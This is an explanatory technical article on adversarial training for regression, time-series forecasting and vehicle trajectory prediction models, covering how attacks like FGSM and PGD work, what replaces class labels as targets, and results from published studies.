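# Adversarial training for sequence and regression models without class labels

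## What adversarial training is and what the class label does in it

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model withstand small, deliberate changes to its input. During training, an attack algorithm alters each input to raise the model's error, and the model learns to give the right answer on the altered version. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "cat" and "lorry". Each training picture has a class label that gives the right answer. Models that predict a house price, tomorrow's electricity demand or the path of a car over the next three seconds have no class labels, so the method needs something else in place of the label.

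### Adversarial examples and how attackers make them

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed very slightly, in a direction chosen to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, classified an image by shifting the pixel values by .007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

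Their explanation is mostly that many small changes add up. Suppose a unit in the network sums n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who moves every input by a small amount ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with n, which is large for an image, even though each input still moves by only ε. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less, because its effects mostly cancel.

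The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. Most work on images measures this change in the maximum norm (ℓ∞), so ε caps the change to any single pixel. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, spends the whole budget in one move. The attacker runs the image x through the network and computes the loss L, a number that measures how far the output lies from the true label y. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network, then gives the gradient of the loss for each pixel, which shows whether brightening that pixel would raise the loss or lower it. The attacker keeps only the sign of each gradient and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

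x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits when the budget was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A single large step works well only where the loss rises in something like a straight line. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead, and it became the usual attack for both training and testing after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their method on it. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there and takes an FGSM-like step of size α. If any pixel has strayed outside the budget, the attacker moves it back to the edge, which is the "projection" (written Π below). The next step starts from the new point:

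xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

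### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, S is the set of changes that the budget allows, and the inner maximisation searches for the change δ that raises the loss on one example the most. E averages this worst-case loss over the data, and the outer minimisation chooses parameters that make the average small. In practice, training alternates between the two: PGD alters a batch of images, then an ordinary training step updates the network on the altered images with their original labels. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions. Real networks don't meet its assumptions, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

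The inner attack has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples with a large budget, it overfitted to the narrow set of changes FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

Their 2017 network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has since collected results for 186 adversarially trained classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them reaches 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at the same budget. Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat, but it clearly makes classifiers more robust.

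### What the class label supplies

One role of the label y in the min-max formula is to provide a target that stays correct when the input is perturbed. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel value changes slightly, so the trainer can reuse the old label for the new picture. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to requesting labels for new points, except that a rule replaces the human annotator by copying the label of a nearby point. Copying is safe as long as the classes are far apart relative to the perturbation budget.

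The label also determines whether an attack has worked. An attack works if the network outputs any other class, so there is no need to choose an error threshold. The robust error is the share of examples for which some allowed change produces a wrong class.

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the network's predicted class changes. An attacker tries to push an input across the boundary, and a defender tries to move the boundary away from the data. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) showed that, for two classes, robust error is the sum of natural error (the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong) and boundary error (the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary).

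A fixed list of classes also gives the attacker specific wrong answers to aim for. For a handwritten digit, these are the nine other digits. A targeted attack picks one and alters the image to make the model more likely to predict it. Mądry and colleagues included such an attack in their tests.

Finally, a classifier outputs a probability for every class, and some defences compare these probabilities directly. The best known is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues derived from their split of the robust error. Its objective has two terms:

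min over f of E { L(f(X), Y) + max over X′ of L(f(X), f(X′)) / λ }

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the unaltered input X and its label Y. The second penalises the difference between the network's output on X and its output on X′, the altered input for which that difference is largest. A smaller λ puts more weight on robustness. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the penalty as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The search for X′ has to start from a slightly shifted copy of X, because at X both the difference and its gradient are zero. In the 2019 experiments, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 47.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues.

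The TRADES penalty does not contain the label Y, so it can be computed on unlabelled photographs. In this form it still requires classes, because it compares probabilities over a fixed list of them.

### What goes missing in regression and forecasting

The min-max recipe can also be run on a regression model, whose output is a number or a series of numbers. Squared error replaces the classification loss, and the recorded target (the value observed in the data for the unaltered input) replaces y. FGSM and PGD then run as before. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an attack raised an undefended model's root-mean-square error on a wine data set from 0.75 to over 15. However, it is hard to say how much of such a change in the output is a mistake.

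House prices are the simplest case. In *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, Nguyen and Raff (2018) attacked models of several data sets, including the Boston housing data, which has 506 records with 13 features each and the median home value as its target. Their attacker may change every feature by up to 0.1 on a normalised scale. A classifier should ignore a change of that size, but a price model should respond to it, because slightly larger houses are worth slightly more. Nguyen and Raff acknowledge that in regression any change in the input must change the output. They still keep the recorded price as the target after the features change, because nobody knows the function that generates the prices, and they admit in a footnote that this assumption is not strictly true. Their attacker may also change each feature independently, although features such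 as house size and local income tend to move together, so some altered records may describe places that could not exist.

Without class labels, there is also no yes-or-no test of whether an attack succeeded. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) explains that regression has no natural margin, so an attacker can only make the output move as far as possible. Counting successful attacks therefore requires choosing a threshold and a point to measure from. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), which studies models that estimate a quantity from brain recordings, counts an attack as successful if it pushes the output at least t above the true value. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) instead requires a shift of at least θ from the model's own output on the unaltered image. These tests can disagree: if a model's estimate is already too high by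 t, the first test counts a success before any attack, while the second does not. Targeted attacks can no longer aim for a particular wrong class, only for a direction such as "higher" or "lower". *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) leaves them out because regression has no margin.

Choosing a threshold is difficult in electricity demand forecasting, for example. Demand depends on temperature, weather, the hour and the season, and forecasters mostly get their temperatures from outside services, which *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) identifies as easy for an attacker to exploit. In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), altering the temperature by at most 1°F changed a forecast of Swiss demand by over 500 megawatts at some time steps. Part of that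 change may be correct, since people do use more or less electricity as the temperature changes, but there is no label to show which part.

A forecaster reads a whole history of values, so an attacker also has to avoid sudden jumps that would look suspicious. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) therefore studies stealthy attackers, whose changes have to get past a detector. Even with this restriction, the attacks raised the mean absolute error on a San Francisco traffic dataset from 0.012 to 0.069. A detector helps little against an attack that imitates a traffic jam. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) points out that congestion is a valid input, so a model that learns to ignore the imitation also learns to ignore real jams.

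*Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies models for self-driving cars that predict the next three seconds of a vehicle's path from two seconds of its past positions, a road map and the movements of other vehicles. The attacker drives a crafted path that stays within one metre of the original and that a car could physically follow. Under attack, the average displacement error (ADE, the mean distance between predicted and actual positions) of a model called LaneGCN rose from 1.32 to 5.17 metres. Jiao and colleagues use an error threshold instead of checking whether a predicted class is correct. Instead of aiming for a particular wrong class, an attacker can try to shift the predicted path sideways or along the road. They also report that popular defences for classifiers, including TRADES, either do not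 apply to this task or do badly on it.

### Autoencoders and the other meaning of "adversarial"

The discussion of image reconstruction, the last task here, uses three terms. An encoder is a network, or part of one, that compresses an input into a shorter list of numbers. The latent space is the space of all such lists, so each list is a point in it. A decoder turns a latent point into the model's output, such as a picture or a path.

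An autoencoder joins an encoder to a decoder and learns to reproduce its input. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over latent points, usually as a mean and a spread, and the decoder receives a point drawn at random from it. Training adds a penalty, again a KL divergence, that keeps these distributions close to a simple one such as the bell curve. Decoding a new draw from the simple distribution then tends to produce a plausible picture.

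*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* found that autoencoders and models that colour black-and-white photographs are also vulnerable to attack. For an autoencoder, it is unclear what the target should be when the input has been attacked. An autoencoder that reproduces the altered picture has copied its input faithfully but kept the attacker's change, while one that restores the original has resisted the attack but failed to copy its input. The surrounding pixels help somewhat, because they limit which changes look natural, but they are not enough to determine which output is correct.

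The word "adversarial" also has a second meaning in work on autoencoders. An adversarial autoencoder shapes its latent space with a discriminator, a separate network that learns to distinguish the encoder's latent points from samples of a chosen distribution. The encoder learns to produce points that the discriminator can't tell from those samples. Unlike adversarial training, this process doesn't require altered examples, and it relies on a discriminator, which adversarial training doesn't need. Jiao and colleagues use both methods together.

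### Choosing a target for the altered input

Statisticians face the same choice when they define robustness for regression. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, treat each recorded value Y as the sum of a true function f(X) and random noise. One can then measure the error on an altered input X′ against f(X) or against Y. Measuring against Y assumes that the attacker knows the recorded outcome. For absolute error, the error against Y exceeds the error against f(X) by at most the average size of the noise. Peng and Yang also show that the TRADES objective can be adapted to squared error. With λ set to 1, and after subtracting the variance of the noise, it agrees with the squared error against f(X) up to a constant factor.

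Both measures keep the answer fixed at its value for the original input, rather than using f(X′), the true value at the input the attacker has altered. For a house price or a demand forecast, f(X′) may be the value one wants. Researchers disagree about what a model should learn to output for an altered input when there is no class label. Some use the model's own output on the unaltered input as the target, others use a reconstruction or a label constructed in the latent space, and some smooth the inputs instead of using adversarial training.

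## Keeping the recorded value as the target and changing the loss

The simplest replacement for the class label is the recorded target. If an attack changes an input only slightly, the correct output should also change only slightly, so the recorded value remains nearly correct and only the loss function has to change. Jiao and colleagues reason this way in their baseline for vehicle paths, treating the path the vehicle actually took as the correct answer because the attacker changes the past positions very little. A simple bound supports this choice. If the attack changes the input by at most ε, and the true output changes by at most K for each unit of change in the input, the recorded target is off by at most Kε. When ε is small enough, this error is smaller than the noise already in the records.

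The argument for keeping the recorded value is stronger when the attacker falsifies data without changing the world. Feeding false sensor readings to a traffic forecaster does not alter the traffic, and lying about the age of a house does not make it newer, so the recorded target stays exactly right however large the lie. The target becomes an approximation only when the change is real, as when a car drives a slightly different path, and keeping it fixed can then bias the model.

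Standard adversarial training for regression is the min-max objective with the recorded target as y:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of ℓ( y − f(x + δ) ) ]

The function ℓ turns an error r into a penalty. Three choices are common:

- squared loss: ℓ(r) = r²
- absolute loss: ℓ(r) = |r|
- smooth-L1 loss: ℓ(r) = 0.5r² if |r| < 1, and |r| − 0.5 otherwise

The squared, absolute and smooth-L1 losses all grow with the size of r, so when the output is a single number, they share the same worst-case perturbation, the one that pushes the output farthest from the target. They differ in the training step that follows. The gradient of the squared loss grows in proportion to the error, so a few inputs with large errors can dominate a batch. The gradient of the absolute loss has the same size for every error. Smooth-L1, which Jiao and colleagues use, acts like the squared loss on small errors and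 like the absolute loss on large ones. When the output is a path or a forecast of many steps, the loss adds up the errors over all the outputs, and the choice of loss also affects the attack. Under squared loss, an attacker gains more from one large error than from several moderate ones with the same total.

### The worst case for a linear model

PGD only approximates the inner maximisation for a neural network, but a linear model has an exact solution. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) use this solution in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* to work out how adversarial training affects linear regression.

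Suppose the model predicts wᵀx, a sum of the features x weighted by w. Its residual is r = y − wᵀx. When the attacker adds δ to the input, the residual becomes r − wᵀδ. The dual norm of the weights, written ‖w‖*, is by definition the largest value that |wᵀδ| can take when δ has size 1. A budget of ε therefore lets the attacker move the prediction by anything up to ε‖w‖* in either direction. The harmful direction is the one that adds to the existing error, which gives

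max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (r − wᵀδ)² = ( |r| + ε‖w‖* )²

The dual norm ‖w‖* depends on which norm measures the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, it is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, ‖w‖₁. For an ℓ2 budget, it is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, ‖w‖₂.

For example, if a linear model with weights (1, −2) makes a prediction that is 0.5 too low, the residual is 0.5. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lowers the first feature by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The prediction falls by 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the residual grows to 0.8. The squared loss rises from 0.25 to 0.64, the absolute loss from 0.5 to 0.8, and the smooth-L1 loss from 0.125 to 0.32. With a Euclidean budget of 0.1, the prediction can move by only 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22, and the squared loss reaches about 0.52.

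Following the gradient gives the same attack. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, show that a single FGSM step is the best possible ℓ∞ attack on a linear regression, so the repeated steps of PGD do not improve on it. Ribeiro and colleagues extend the closed form to other convex losses that grow with the absolute error |r|, where the attack replaces |r| with |r| + ε‖w‖*.

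They also derive the matching formula for two-class problems, where the attack subtracts ε‖w‖* from the margin, the score by which the model favours the true class. The label alone determines the harmful direction in classification, whereas in regression the direction depends on whether the current prediction is too high or too low, so it can flip as the model changes during training.

### Lasso, ridge regression and the choice of budget

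Multiplying out the worst-case loss gives three terms:

r² + 2ε‖w‖*|r| + ε²‖w‖*²

In the example these are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.09. The first is the ordinary squared loss, and the other two penalise large weights. Statisticians have long used such penalties to keep models from fitting noise. Lasso adds λ‖w‖₁ to the mean squared error, where λ sets the penalty's strength, and tends to make many weights exactly zero. Ridge regression adds λ‖w‖₂² and shrinks all the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues found that adversarial training resembles lasso with an ℓ∞ budget and ridge regression with an ℓ2 budget. They traced how each weight changes as the budget or λ varies, using records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each. The curves for ℓ∞ adversarial training and lasso were almost indistinguishable.

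The match with lasso is exact when every target is positive, every feature averages zero over the data, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. The middle term contains |r|, which normally varies with the weights, but under these conditions the average of |r| equals the average target, so the middle term becomes a constant times ‖w‖*. Any solution of ℓ∞ adversarial training that meets these conditions is also a lasso solution for some λ, though there is no formula for finding λ from ε.

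When a model has more weights than data points and can fit the data perfectly in many ways, ridge regression and lasso approach the perfect fit with the smallest weights only as λ shrinks to zero. Adversarial training instead reaches that fit exactly for every budget below a threshold. For example, take a single data point with target 1 and an input x of length 1, and let the weights be a times x. The worst-case error under an ℓ2 budget ε is then |1 − a| + ε|a|, which is a straight line with slope ε − 1 between a = 0 and a = 1. The best choice is therefore a = 1, a perfect fit, for any budget below 1, and a = 0, which ignores the input, for any budget above 1. In a simulation with 60 data points and 200 features, Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same abrupt switch at the threshold they had calculated.

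A small budget therefore does not stop a large linear model from fitting the noise in its targets, though the model may still resist attacks. Ribeiro and colleagues bound the extra error under attack by a quantity proportional to the test budget divided by the threshold, and in their simulated data the threshold rose as they added features. The bound assumes that training and attack use the same norm. If the model's weights have the smallest Euclidean norm but the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget, adding features can make the model more vulnerable.

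The likeness to lasso also bears on how to choose ε. Suppose the targets come from a true linear function plus noise, and let e be the list of noise values, X the table of inputs and n the number of records. The standard guarantee for lasso's prediction error holds only if λ exceeds 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/n. Twice the noise requires twice the λ, so one has to know the noise level to set it. For adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget, Ribeiro and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee under the condition

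ε > 3‖Xᵀe‖∞ / ‖e‖₁

Doubling the noise doubles this fraction's numerator and denominator, so the required budget stays the same. This is probably because the middle term of the expanded loss multiplies the penalty on the weights by |r|, so noisier data, which have larger residuals, get a stronger penalty at the same ε. For normally distributed noise and p features of bounded size, a budget proportional to √(log p / n) is enough.

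Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on genetic data from wheat, where the true noise is unknown, so they computed a budget from random numbers instead. The predictions were about as accurate as those of a lasso whose λ they had tuned by cross-validation (repeatedly holding back part of the data to test each setting). A budget chosen this way suits prediction, but it doesn't account for how much a real attacker can change. In their simulations, the best budget for training was not always the attack's budget at test time.

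These results cover linear models. A smooth neural network is roughly linear near a given input, with the gradient of its output with respect to the input replacing w, so for small budgets adversarial training mostly penalises large gradients. For larger budgets, the linear formulas are only a guide.

### Attacks that aim in a direction

The simplest attacks on vehicle path prediction raise the average displacement error (ADE) or the final displacement error, which is the distance between the predicted and real positions at the last step. But a driver who wants a self-driving car to brake needs the predicted path to swerve into that car's lane, and an equally large error in the other direction would not make it brake.

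Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore measure the error in a chosen direction:

D = (1/T) · Σₜ (pₜ − sₜ)ᵀ R(sₜ₊₁, sₜ)

Here pₜ is the predicted position at step t, sₜ is the real position, and T is the number of predicted steps. R is a unit vector that runs along the line from one real position to the next for longitudinal error, and at right angles to that line for lateral error. Multiplying the error by R keeps only the part in R's direction.

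Suppose a car drives straight ahead and the predicted path lies 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres to its left at three successive steps. The average leftward error is 1 metre, the average rightward error is −1 metre and the average forward error is zero. A prediction that is 1 metre too far left at one step and 1 metre too far right at the next has an ADE of 1 metre, but its average lateral error is zero because the two errors cancel. A high value of D therefore requires a steady shift to one side, as in a lane change.

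Zhang, Hu and colleagues attack with PGD under the same one-metre limit that Jiao and colleagues use. They chose it because lanes in their data are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane stays in the lane when shifted by up to a metre. Speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes must also stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the data. If a perturbation breaks any of these limits, the attack scales down the whole perturbation by a single factor until it meets them all.

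Across ten combinations of model and data set, the attacks raised ADE by 167% on average. Directional attacks produced lateral errors of 2.03 metres and longitudinal errors of 3.84 metres. For the GRIP++ model on urban driving data, the average leftward error rose from about −0.01 to 2.65 metres. Even when the attack could move positions by only 0.2 metres, it raised ADE by an average of 86% across three models on the same data.

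Zhang, Hu and colleagues set their threshold for a successful attack at half a lane width, about 1.85 metres, and 62.2% of their attacks exceed it. Jiao and colleagues note that a lateral error of 0.3 metres is generally enough to enter the next lane on local roads in the United States. A one-metre shift would therefore count as a failed attack under the first threshold, even though it is more than three times the error Jiao and colleagues describe.

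Later work has added other goals. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) lists attacks that pull the prediction towards a particular path, although an attacker can often reach only a narrow range of paths this way. It also lists attacks that fake a collision by pulling the prediction towards the self-driving car's own path. *DTP-Attack* (2026) turns the four directional measures into yes-or-no criteria, then searches for the smallest change to the driven path that meets the chosen one. This restores something like a decision boundary, whose position the attacker chooses.

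Training against directional attacks also departs from the min-max formula, in which both levels optimise the same quantity. The attack raises D, while the training step still minimises the ordinary loss against the recorded path.

### Results for vehicle paths

Zhang, Hu and colleagues decided against adversarial training because it takes a lot of computation and, in their view, generalises poorly from one attack goal to another. One of their alternatives was to add random, physically possible perturbations to the training paths.

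Jiao and colleagues later compared standard adversarial training with a similar random method. They ran adversarial training only on paths where the error under attack exceeded their threshold. On Argoverse 1, a collection of real driving scenes, random perturbations during training lowered the ADE under attack from 5.17 metres to 4.62, and standard adversarial training lowered it to 3.79. Against lateral attacks, the lateral error fell from 1.66 metres to 1.09 with random perturbations and 0.67 with adversarial training. (The adversarial training figures are averages over models trained on three different attacks.)

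Searching for the worst perturbation therefore helped more than drawing one at random, but it still gave only partial protection. On the simpler ApolloScape data, which have no road maps, adversarial training lowered the ADE under attack only from 3.93 to 3.68 metres.

### Results for traffic and other forecasts

In traffic forecasting, an attacker can also choose which sensors to falsify. In *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023) trained a network that reads an hour of measurements from many road sensors and predicts the next hour. They kept the recorded traffic as the target and used squared error for both the attack and the training step. The attacker could falsify 10% of the sensors during training and 20% in the tests.

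The budget was 0.5 on data scaled from 0 to 1, so a false reading could be off by half the full range. With a change this large, the recorded target is still correct here only because falsifying the readings does not change the actual traffic.

In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that, surprisingly, attacking more sensors during training made the model less robust, and attacking 80% of them made training unstable. Always attacking the same sensors, such as those with the most connections, also worked poorly. Finding the most damaging subset exactly is computationally intractable for a large network, so they trained a second network to pick the sensors one at a time. Its reward is how much more forecasting error its choice causes than a simple rule's choice. The raw error would be a misleading reward because it falls anyway as the forecaster becomes more robust. They also added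 a term that pulls the forecast on altered data towards the previous epoch's forecast on unaltered data, to keep the model from forgetting earlier attacks.

Most of the improvement came from plain adversarial training with randomly chosen sensors. On speed data from the San Francisco Bay Area, the undefended model had a mean absolute error of 6.42 under an attack on random sensors. Plain adversarial training reduced it to 2.19 and the full method to 2.02. On the flow data, the errors were 84.78, 26.19 and 25.69, and the gap between the two defences was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

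*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* limits the attack with a detector instead of a fixed budget. State space models carry an internal summary of a series from one time step to the next. The forecaster is first trained on unaltered data. PGD then alters windows of past values step by step, stopping just before the detector would raise an alarm, and the forecaster trains further on the altered windows with the true future values as targets. The main experiment predicts one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hours. Its main detector is a small autoencoder that raises an alarm when it reconstructs the incoming data badly, with a threshold that allows four or five false alarms a month.

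The study reports that training against detector-limited attacks gives about 10% more robustness than training against attacks with a fixed size limit. This figure compares the error per unit of perturbation, which was 0.35 with the detector and 0.39 with the fixed limit. The total error under attack was higher with the detector (225, compared with 154) because the attacker could make larger changes. The study doesn't report the forecaster's error under attack before the extra training for the electricity data, though it does for three other series.

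| Data | Source | Attacked error, no defence | Attacked error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area traffic speed | Liu and colleagues | 6.42 | 2.19 |
| California traffic flow | Liu and colleagues | 84.78 | 26.19 |
| San Francisco traffic | *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* | 0.0692 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* | 12.06 | 10.10 |
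| US births | *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* | 380.3 | 367.2 |

The gains in the last three rows are small, and even so they overstate the defence's effect. On the river data, the extra training lowered the error on unaltered inputs by more than it lowered the error under attack, so the amount the attack added to the error rose from 1.44 to 2.75. On the births data, the attack added only about 1 both before and after the extra training, so there was little to defend against.

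The results may differ from those for the road sensors because a forecaster that is given only one series has no other series to check a suspicious reading against. When most road sensors are accurate, a model can learn to compare a suspicious reading with those of neighbouring sensors. The two studies also differ in their models, attacks and budgets, so the comparison is only rough.

The choice of inner attack may also matter. With a different detector that measures the size of the forecasting error, an attack that needs no access to the model raised the undefended error on the births data to 922, compared with 380 under PGD. PGD can miss much stronger attacks on these models, and training a forecaster only on PGD examples leaves those attacks out.

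*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) studies an attacker who disturbs the forecast of one series by altering a few of the others. A fixed target suits this case especially well because the attack changes neither the history nor the recorded future of the forecast series. The paper proposes a min-max defence and randomized smoothing against such attacks.

### An attacker who wants a particular value

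Standard adversarial training assumes an attacker who wants the largest possible error in either direction. Few people with a stake in a prediction want that. In the linear example, where the prediction was 0.5 too low, the worst-case attack pushed it down further. If the prediction were a house's valuation, the seller would instead use the same budget to raise it by 0.3, which would reduce the squared loss from 0.25 to 0.04.

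In *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025) model this kind of attacker as a player in a game. The learner first chooses the weights of a linear model. The adversary then alters some of the records to bring their predictions as close as possible to a target value z = y + ν, where ν is the desired overstatement. Each altered record must stay similar to the original, so that a five-year-old house does not become thousands of years old. The learner minimises the combined squared error on the untouched and altered records, with the true value y as the target for both.

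A linear prediction depends only on the weighted sum of the features, so many different lies can produce the same valuation. Benfield and colleagues assume that the adversary, when several lies serve it equally well, picks the one that hurts the learner most. Optimisation researchers call such a game "pessimistic".

They tested the method on quality scores for 4,898 bottles of wine and sale prices for 414 houses, with adversaries who aimed two standard deviations above the true value. On both data sets, the error was lowest when the adversary controlled two training records. As the adversary controlled more records, the error rose to roughly that of ordinary linear regression, because the model was trained against more manipulation than the test data contained. The benefit therefore depends on a good estimate of how common manipulation will be.

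Because the method works on the original features, it also shows which ones the adversary changes. For wine, the adversary changed alcohol content the most and citric acid very little. Benfield and colleagues conclude that citric acid may be especially easy to exploit, since a small change was enough. Citric acid may instead have little weight in the model, in which case a dishonest producer would gain almost nothing by lying about it.

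## Models that predict many possible futures

The recorded value is a weaker guide when several outcomes were reasonable. A car that slows down before a junction may turn left or right, but the data contain only the turn it made. Many path predictors therefore produce several paths for each history, and researchers usually score each predictor on whichever of its paths is closest to the recorded one. Sampling and scoring this way make damaging perturbations harder to find, and training against a weak attack does little to protect the model.

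### Scoring the best of K guesses

Suppose that half the cars at a junction end up 10 metres to the left, half end up 10 metres to the right, and a model can make two guesses. If the loss averages the squared errors of both guesses, guessing one turn each way gives a loss of (0 + 400)/2 = 200, while guessing straight ahead twice gives 100, so the model learns to predict a path that no car takes. *Multiple Future Prediction Leveraging Synthetic Trajectories* (2020) describes the same problem in trained networks, which produce averaged predictions when the loss penalises every guess against a single recorded path.

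*Motion Prediction Under Multimodality with Conditional Stochastic Networks* (2017) proposed penalising only the best guess. For paths, this best-of-K loss is usually

min over k of ‖Ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ − Y‖²

where Y is the recorded path and Ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th of K predicted paths. In the junction example, guessing both turns now costs nothing, whichever way the car goes.

The loss also distorts the model's probabilities. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, proved that it leads a model to learn roughly the square root of the true probability density. If one path is nine times as likely as another, the model treats it as only about three times as likely. Its guesses are therefore too spread out, but this doesn't worsen a best-of-K score.

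### The conditional variational autoencoder

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) is a variational autoencoder whose parts all receive the history X as well. It has three parts:

- The prior turns X into a bell curve over latent codes Z, with mean μ(X) and spread σ(X).
- The recognition network also produces a bell curve over Z, but from both X and the recorded future Y. It works only during training, since nobody knows Y at the time of prediction.
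- The decoder turns X and one latent code into a path.

To predict, the model draws K codes from the prior and decodes each of them, so one code may lead to a left turn and another to a right turn. The training loss has three terms:

L_total(X, Y) = −E[ log p(Y | X, Z) ] + KL( q(Z | X, Y) ‖ p(Z | X) ) + min over k of ‖Ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ − Y‖²

The first term trains the decoder to reproduce the recorded path from the recognition network's codes. The KL term keeps the recognition network's distribution q and the prior's distribution p close, as in an ordinary variational autoencoder. The last term is the best-of-K loss.

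Some predictors, such as Social-GAN, instead use a generator and a discriminator, as an adversarial autoencoder does for its latent space. Social-GAN replaces the first two terms with the discriminator's loss and keeps the best-of-K term.

### How random sampling hides the gradient

In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) tried ordinary min-max training on such models. The obvious attack looks for the change δ to the history that maximizes the error of the best of the K paths. However, every attack step draws new latent codes, so the gradient changes between steps for reasons unrelated to δ. PGD therefore wastes many of its steps, and the model trains on histories that are not very harmful.

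Taking the minimum over K paths can leave an attack stuck at a local maximum, even when the codes stay fixed. Suppose two guesses lie 1 metre to the left and 1.5 metres to the right of the recorded position, and the attack shifts both by the same amount. The left guess has the smallest error, 1 metre, so the gradient moves both guesses left. After 0.25 metres both errors are 1.25 metres, and moving further left would reduce the smallest error by bringing the right guess closer to the recorded position. An attack that takes small steps stops there, although moving both guesses 3 metres right from their starting positions would raise the smallest error to 2 metres.

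The solution of Cao and colleagues, which they call RobustTraj, starts with a "deterministic attack". It replaces the random codes with the mean of the prior, decodes a single path and maximises that path's error:

δ = arg max over δ in S of ‖ D(X + δ, μ(X + δ)) − Y ‖²

D is the decoder and S is the set of allowed changes. Altering the history changes the path directly through the decoder and indirectly through the mean code, and the gradient includes both effects. The attack no longer involves random draws or a minimum over guesses. The model still produces several random paths when it trains on the altered history.

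They compared this deterministic attack with two others that also avoid sampling. The "latent attack" maximises the KL divergence between the recognition network's distributions for the original and altered histories, and the "context attack" maximises the change in the features the network computes from the history. Neither directly maximises the error of the predicted path, but training against them gave similar protection. For a small version of the AgentFormer predictor and a one-metre budget, the ADE under attack was 4.71 metres after training on latent attacks, 4.78 after context attacks and 4.35 after deterministic attacks, compared with 9.20 after ordinary adversarial training. Most of the benefit seems to come from a steady gradient, whichever quantity the attack maximises.

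Hidden gradients do not make a model safe in use, since some attacks, such as *DTP-Attack*, need no gradients at all.

### Why the model may learn to ignore its input

The altered histories also change throughout training, because each update to the network changes the δ that the attack finds. The changes to the positions stay within the budget, but the features f(X + δ) can change much more, because nothing limits how much the network amplifies a small change. Cao and colleagues argue that this makes the features so noisy that the model stops using them. The decoder can instead rely on the latent code, which during training comes from a recognition network that has seen the true future.

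A path predictor that ignores the history would be perfectly robust to changes in it, but it would predict the same range of futures for a turning car as for a parked one.

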